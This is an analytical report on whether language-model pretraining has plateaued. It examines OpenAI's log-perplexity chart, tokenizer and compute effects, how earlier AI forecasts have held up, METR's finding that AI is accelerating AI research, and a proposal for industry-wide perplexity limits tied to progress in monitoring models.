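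GPT-4.5 is the exception in the flat stretch. OpenAI trained it at a much larger scale than the models around it, and its loss was much lower than theirs. It was about as low as that of GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months later. A scaling law predicts this result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger runs had stopped working.

On Mowshowitz's reading, the improvement in the base model began with GPT-5.3, not with GPT-5.2 as outsiders had guessed. GPT-5.2 had seemed likely to have a better base model than GPT-5.1 because it cost 40% more and its training data ended 11 months later. GPT-5.3-Codex had the same price and cutoff date as GPT-5.2, which suggested that they shared a base model. This error is a reason for caution about other claims that two products share a base model.

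### Why products improved while the loss stayed flat

Reasoning training explains most of this, and it leaves the base model's loss unchanged. But OpenAI also had two or three years of improvements in data and methods to apply to its base models, which should have lowered their loss even without more chips.

OpenAI seems to have used much of that progress to make its models cheaper. GPT-4 originally cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.1 cost $1.25 and $10. Prices also depend on hardware and profit margins, but a 24-fold drop for input and a 6-fold drop for output, at about the same pretraining loss, suggest that the newer models were considerably smaller.

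The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how much improvement in loss a developer gives up this way. If a developer with ten times GPT-4's compute makes its model eight times smaller than the optimum and trains it on eight times as much text, it gets only about 37% of the reduction in loss that the extra compute could have brought. With an even smaller model, the whole reduction can disappear. The smaller model costs less to run, but a chart of loss by date doesn't show those savings.

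An average over all tokens can also hide important changes. Suppose that one token in a hundred decides whether a program works, and a new model gives the correct choice a probability of 50% instead of 10%. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by only 0.016, although the model is five times as likely to choose correctly. That is about half the difference in loss between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model. The average loss can also fall without any important change, if a model only gets better at predicting routine formatting.

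### Weaknesses in the measurements

A change of tokenizer could have produced the kind of measurement artefact that Ord suspects. The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o. It has about 200,000 tokens in its vocabulary instead of 100,000, so it can fit more text into each token. Longer tokens are usually harder to predict, and the loss is an average per token, so the new tokenizer could raise the loss even if the model predicted the same text equally well.

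Suppose GPT-4 has an average loss of 0.913 per token on a 100-token passage, for a total of 91.3. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 95 tokens and a new model predicts the text equally well, the total is still 91.3, but the average rises to 0.961, which makes the new model look worse. That increase of 0.048 is more than half the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Mowshowitz mentions the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, the base models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 could have improved noticeably while the chart stayed flat.

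Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring bits per byte instead, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes of text rather than the number of tokens. If GPT-4's tokens averaged four bytes in the example, both models would score 0.329 bits per byte. The correction matters even more when comparing models from different companies. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* compared 19 models from five families on Wikipedia text and found that differences in tokenization changed perplexity by up to 21.6%.

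The new tokenizer is a much less likely explanation for the drop in 2026, because OpenAI had introduced it two years earlier. For a tokenizer change to cause the drop, OpenAI would have had to switch again, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out data, which makes the absolute figures uncertain. But every model predicted the same text, so much of the random error should cancel when we compare them. A bigger problem is that a company's code doesn't represent the full range of material a model has to handle. OpenAI warns that the measure is a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. The same caution applies to later models if the share of code in their training changed. Raschka, who reads the chart as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, includes decisions about how much code to use in the unglamorous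 work that may still bring gains. More code could lower the loss on OpenAI's test while doing little for history or translation.

The age of the test text could also matter. If the snapshot is recent, its code probably uses software libraries that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4, which would make older models look worse. It might also contain code written by OpenAI's models, in a style that would be easier for their successors to predict. But these effects should have produced a steady improvement from model to model through 2024 and 2025, and the chart shows hardly any. Microsoft's model, which reached a loss far below GPT-4's, provides a partly independent check, since Microsoft is a different developer but has long worked closely with OpenAI.

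OpenAI's chart plots loss only by date, and its most important omission is compute. Even Raschka would like to see the same results plotted against training FLOP.

### The improvement in 2026

Without that chart, we can still roughly estimate where the trend should have led. We assume that GPT-4 had ten times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, counting better methods as well as more chips, and that each tenfold increase removes 29% of the loss above the floor, as in the original Chinchilla example. The 0.08 drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 then implies a floor of about 0.71 on OpenAI's code.

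Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year. At that rate, a given number of chips could achieve as much in 2025 as 27 times as many could in 2022, when GPT-4 was pretrained. On these assumptions, a 2025 base model trained with GPT-4's compute should have had a loss of about 0.83. GPT-5.2's loss was much higher. OpenAI's base models did fall below the trend in this sense, although the tokenizer and the choice of smaller models could account for much of the shortfall.

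By the same calculation, going from 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.76 would take about 17,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. If OpenAI trained it on 40 to 100 times GPT-4's actual compute, as the available figures suggest for GPT-6 Astra, better methods would raise the effective increase to between 2,000 and 8,000 times. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore did somewhat better than the old trend, or about as well. We can't tell which, because rounding would allow the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to be 0.085 instead of 0.08, which would reduce the 17,000 to a few thousand. The estimate also uses exponents from small models trained on web text. OpenAI's expectation of reaching 0.68 to 0.70 would be impossible with a floor of 0.71, so at least one assumption is slightly off.

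OpenAI attributes the acceleration more to its long-term investments in research and compute than to automation, though it says AI systems have contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

Some evidence suggests that research problems contributed to the flat stretch. The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had run into trouble with a new pretraining method and was fixing it in a model code-named Garlic. If that is right, some of the improvement in 2026 was the delayed result of earlier work, and a shortage of chips was not the only reason OpenAI's base models had not improved.

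### Larger base models at other companies

Meta had the most visible failure. In April 2025 it announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model still in training that had nearly 2 trillion parameters and used 288 billion of them for each token. Meta said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several mathematics and science tests and that it had helped train the smaller Llama 4 Maverick. The following month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta later switched to a new family of models.

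Behemoth was not an especially large training run, though it is often grouped with GPT-4.5 as a sign that very large models disappoint. Meta trained the Llama 4 family on about 30 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion comes to about 5.2e25 FLOP, or 2.6 times the estimate for GPT-4. A competitor with better data or methods could easily make up for a difference of that size. Behemoth is therefore better evidence of Meta's difficulties in 2025 than of what happens at ten or a hundred times GPT-4's scale.

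Google reported the opposite. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, wrote that better pretraining had produced a drastic jump over Gemini 2.5, as large as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". He was promoting his own product, and Google published neither the loss nor the compute. But he credited pretraining when it was more fashionable to credit reinforcement learning. The date also fits the hardware explanation, since Google had chips that could serve a large model before OpenAI did.

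Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is better evidence about the value of a large base model. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of its Opus models. This suggests that Mythos is considerably larger, though a high price can also reflect scarce chips or weak competition. Its time horizon was too long for METR's tests to measure reliably, but it had extensive reasoning training, so we can't credit its results to size alone. Still, a large base model with good reasoning training was evidently a much more attractive product than GPT-4.5, which customers had rejected at a higher price.

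### Loss, value and size

There is no good evidence that loss has plateaued in the strict sense, because nobody has shown that a large training run missed the loss its scaling law predicted. GPT-4.5 is evidence against such a plateau, and even Ord thinks the scaling laws may well hold. OpenAI's other base models improved slowly until late 2025, which shows that the company did not reach a lower loss, but there are several reasons this could have happened even if the scaling law held.

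A model's usefulness is harder to judge, because it need not increase as loss falls. To illustrate his doubts about the remaining training text, Ord imagines a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its loss would keep falling as it got better at predicting nursery rhymes, but it would not become much more capable of anything else.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why perplexity may be unsuitable for choosing between models. PYMNTS, a business news site, summarizes the Google DeepMind researchers' objection as a warning that a low score does not prove accuracy. A less accurate model can even have a lower loss. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 99.5%. The other is right 80% of the time and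 always gives its answer a probability of 80%. The first model's loss is higher, at 0.53 compared with 0.50, because it is more overconfident.

These objections show that the loss can mislead, but OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that it usually didn't. Its models became much better at cybersecurity and mathematics as their losses fell below 0.8, although reasoning training was improving too. Nobody had forecast these gains from the loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. So the value of a larger base model, relative to spending the same money on reasoning training, probably did stall in 2024 and early 2025 but had probably recovered by 2026.

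The size of OpenAI's flagship models clearly plateaued for a while, and list prices suggest that this ended with GPT-5.5. OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens for GPT-5.1, $1.75 for GPT-5.2, $2.50 for GPT-5.4 and $5 for GPT-5.5, after two years in which its flagship models had mostly become cheaper. The increase for GPT-5.4 may have had more to do with its longer context than with its size. But GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4 for both input and output, which is what we would expect if OpenAI had returned to a larger base model.

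## What a plateau would mean for the next few years

OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, but we can't infer from this whether they will still be improving in 2028. Most AI forecasts depend on an assumption about whether models will keep improving, even when the forecaster doesn't state it. Several forecasts from 2024 and early 2025 are now old enough to check.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

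Sutskever thought in late 2024 that enlarging pretraining alone had stopped producing worthwhile gains, but most people who made detailed forecasts assumed that scaling would continue. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* put the largest feasible training run of 2030 at 2e29 FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Nesov expected runs of up to 5e27 FLOP in 2026.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled an argument for very fast progress that he had found fairly convincing early that year. The argument was that developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, and if their large training runs also worked well, AI might complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research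 during 2027. The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written another scenario in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that it had described the following four years imperfectly but reasonably well.

| Forecast | Assumption about scaling | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever: enlarging pretraining no longer pays off | Plateau | OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat until late 2025, then fell by about 0.15 in a year |
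| Epoch AI: 2e29 FLOP feasible by 2030 | No plateau before 2030 | Still possible |
| Nesov: up to 5e27 FLOP in 2026 | No plateau | About a year late |
| Greenblatt's fast case: eight-hour horizon by August 2025 | No plateau | 214 minutes for GPT-5, at least 16 hours by spring 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: AI takes over AI research in 2027 | No plateau | Behind schedule at first, possibly ahead since |

Epoch's figure of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 looks reasonable so far. To reach it from the 8e26 to 2e27 FLOP of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would need to enlarge its training runs by a factor of 3 to 3.7 a year, which is close to its pace since GPT-4. Sutskever's forecast is harder to judge because he gave few dates or numbers. He also doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI, and nobody has tried one since.

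Greenblatt calculated that METR's time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. He called this somewhat faster progress without any very large jumps, even though developers had used much more reinforcement learning and trained several models well beyond GPT-4's scale. At the time, he thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough large enough to push progress above the trend.

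When the AI Futures Project scored its own scenario, *AI 2027*, it put overall progress at 65% of the predicted pace, according to the newsletter Second Thoughts, but this mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speedup in programming from AI was only 17% of what the project had predicted. AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the forecast, and the project later replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario.

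The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for full automation of coding about three to five years later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) shortened their timelines only slightly.

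A November report from METR had a much larger effect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) recounts that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI was improving roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI was helping. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

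Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also notes that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the trend.

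### If base models stop improving

OpenAI was close to this situation between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when reasoning training kept improving its products while its base models barely changed. But a developer that already uses as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining can no longer scale up reasoning training with little extra compute.

Recent trends could therefore be a poor guide to what comes next. Suppose the time horizon normally doubles every seven months, but the growth of reasoning training shortens this to four months for a year and a half. The horizon then doubles 4.5 times instead of about 2.6, which puts it 13 or 14 months ahead of the old trend. If the doubling time then returns to seven months, the lead stays the same. A forecaster who extended the four-month trend for another three years would overestimate the horizon by a factor of about 14.

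Progress would probably also become less even, since reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks already exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He cites data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI, where it completes much shorter tasks than METR's benchmark suggests. OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% reliability also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's results would predict. The data cover only a few months, and Anthropic has not released anything as detailed. But if the gap between benchmarks and practice is real, relying on reasoning training alone would tend to widen it.

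AI research has both kinds of task. A program can measure whether a change in training lowers the loss, but deciding which ideas deserve a large experiment takes judgement, often called research taste. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), gives this as the main reason AI companies still need human researchers. Reasoning training might therefore automate much of the engineering well before it can replace the people who choose the experiments.

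### If computing power grows more slowly

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov forecast that training compute would grow three to four times more slowly starting between 2027 and 2029. He thought companies could not keep increasing their spending at the current rate unless AI became an enormous commercial success. Measured on a logarithmic scale, that slowdown would reduce annual growth from his estimate of 3.55-fold to between 1.4- and 1.5-fold.

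Developers might run short of good text at about the same time. Nesov suggests that a model using only a small part of its parameters for each token may need around 240 training tokens per active parameter. A training run of 4e27 FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, although developers can apparently repeat text about five times without much harm.

Epoch AI has published arguments on both sides. In *AI in 2030*, its researchers judged that compute, investment, data and electricity could all keep growing on trend until 2030. They thought the most likely causes of a change in these trends were investors losing confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and automation of AI research.

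Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* nevertheless predicts a slowdown soon. Investors could in theory pay for a training run several orders of magnitude larger, but they don't know whether it would earn the money back. They will probably fund one step, see how the product sells and then decide on the next. Larger projects also take longer to build, so investors wait longer between steps. The two forecasts are compatible because the first is mainly about what is physically possible and the second about what people will choose to pay for.

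The supply of chips is growing more slowly than OpenAI's largest training runs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers can exceed that rate for a while by using a larger share of their chips for training, or by training for longer. Epoch AI estimated that training uses about a third of AI's electricity, with experiments and inference using the rest. A developer with that split could triple its largest run only once by moving everything to training.

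Epoch AI also found that training runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expects this trend to end around 2027, when runs reach about nine months, because longer ones make little economic sense. If compute is growing fourfold a year and 1.4-fold of that comes from longer runs, growth would fall to about 2.9-fold a year once runs stop lengthening. But GPT-6 Astra reportedly took only 90 to 120 days to train, so OpenAI may have more room to lengthen its runs than the average suggests.

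Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. After a short adjustment period, the model gives

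growth in horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)

All growth rates are logarithmic. The constant γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and r measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

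Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. At that value, ten times as much training compute would lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 2.8. The points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, with some levelling off among the largest models. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive, because of this levelling off and because they tested only two families.

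They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute starts to grow more slowly around 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. If the levelling off among larger models is real, the delays would be longer. These dates start from a seven-month doubling time, which METR's more recent measurements suggest is too long.

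A simple calculation shows why the assumption about algorithms matters so much. Suppose a developer's compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithms improve threefold, so its effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold, effective compute grows only 4.5-fold. The yearly gain on a logarithmic scale is then

ln(4.5) / ln(15) = 1.504 / 2.708 = 56%

of what it was before. A time horizon that had doubled every four months would now double about every seven. This assumes that the horizon keeps the same relationship to effective compute, that it responds immediately and that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. The table keeps the first two assumptions but varies the third. Its last column shows how long it takes to go from a horizon of 16 hours to one month, or 167 working hours. Without any slowdown, this would take about 14 months.

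| What happens to algorithms | Yearly gain that remains | Doubling time | 16 hours to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| They still improve threefold a year | 56% | 7.2 months | 24 months |
| They depend on compute and on the number of researchers | 34% | 11.6 months | 39 months |
| They depend entirely on compute | 25% | 15.9 months | 54 months |
| They improve ninefold a year because AI does more of the research | 96% | 4.2 months | 14 months |

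The second row uses an alternative model from Whitfill and colleagues, in which researchers contribute about two thirds of the input to algorithmic progress and their number grows 1.6-fold a year. The third row uses their main model. The last row covers a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues exclude, that AI could keep speeding up algorithmic research even when experimental compute grows slowly. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion think something like this will happen. METR's report is directly relevant, but its evidence about bottlenecks isn't public.

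If the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026 and keeps doubling every four months, it will reach one month in mid-2027, before the slowdown Nesov expected. Slower growth in compute from 2028 would then mostly delay later milestones.

### If developers agree to stop

When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they had made specific progress in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible condition is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's chain of thought. They would then agree on the next limit.

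Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. A model in that range typically gives the correct token a probability of about one half. OpenAI's best unreleased model was already at about 0.73. If log-perplexity keeps falling by 0.15 a year, the company's next models would reach 0.70 in two or three months and 0.68 in about four. A limit at this level would therefore restrict development almost immediately.

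Pachocki is particularly concerned that AI will find better ways to pretrain models. OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before the models suddenly began producing major results, and he thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not quickly enough for pretraining to advance safely at the fastest possible pace. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz preferred to base limits on perplexity rather than compute, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, and a limit on compute alone could miss those gains.

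To make the limit fair, developers would need a measure that works across companies. Manheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. A limit on loss per token could stop an Anthropic model before an equally capable OpenAI model.

The AI Futures Project replied on 2 December with *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). They considered a simple version of the proposal, in which developers would train no model with a lower log-perplexity for at least a few months. Their most important objection is that existing base models may already be good enough that further post-training alone could produce a superhuman AI researcher. At that point, a company would rather replace all its human researchers with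 AI than employ the best human researchers without AI. Such a system could probably build still more capable AI without crossing the limit.

Published experiments neither establish nor rule this out. Reinforcement learning has mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve, and greater reliability can let them complete much longer tasks. But judging research ideas is harder to reward automatically than solving mathematics problems. If Larsen and colleagues are right, AI capabilities could improve very rapidly even if loss plateaus.

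Larsen and colleagues also warn of an overhang, in which developers keep discovering better algorithms but cannot use them. If algorithms improve threefold and available training compute grows 3.55-fold during a one-year limit, a developer's next model could use about 11 times as much effective compute as its last. Lifting the limit all at once could therefore cause a sudden jump. In the meantime, competitors might steal the new methods, or one company might break the agreement. For these reasons, they would prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well.

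Companies could also game the measure. A model that gave the letter "Z" a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on any text that contained it, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this, but changes to the tokenizer or training objective might be harder to judge.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it. They argue that an overhang makes a delay counterproductive only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Developers could also lift the limits gradually.

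Sam Altman welcomed the proposal, and Microsoft promised to publish its own pretraining progress. Anthropic had not released comparable figures. Mowshowitz suggests the company may face legal difficulties because it recently sold shares to the public and must observe a quiet period until 14 December. He also cites the company's share prospectus, which says its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Hindustan Times raises the question of whether developers of openly available models would accept a limit. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, Dario Amodei has published a second essay on pacing AI development, with five proposals for legislation.

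### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI researcher had been around 2030.

They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste gives the second half of 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027. Extending companies' own estimates of how much AI helps their employees gives mid-2028. In their earlier model, the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate had a median date of February 2027, although adding an estimate of AI's contribution in May made the result later.

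That last method deserves particular caution because the model had assigned a very low probability to a speed-up as large as METR's, so the forecast depends on a small and unusual set of its simulations. Lifland and colleagues considered several reasons why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, though some rely on AI companies' reports about themselves. Mowshowitz considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not but, barring a deliberate slowdown, would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

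In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". This fits his view that larger base models have become less useful and that the period when reinforcement learning could bring gains with little compute is ending.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. When the institute surveyed its panel in April and May, the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

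| Forecast | Expected result | Plateau assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 | None, including no substantial agreed slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% for the same milestone in 2027 | None, though an agreement would delay it |
| Ord, 2026 | Noticeably slower progress from 2027 | Smaller returns from pretraining and reasoning training |
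| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | One-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 | Compute growth slows from about 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Median date for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters | No common assumption |

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. AI could automate AI research well before it could do every office job better than most professionals. But Lifland and colleagues' second milestone, surpassing top experts at virtually all tasks, is at least as demanding as the institute's definition of AGI. They think it has a substantial chance of arriving two decades before the panel's median date. The panel answered before METR's report, and the institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That makes the panel's dates look too late, but it doesn't establish that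 AI can automate research by the end of 2027.
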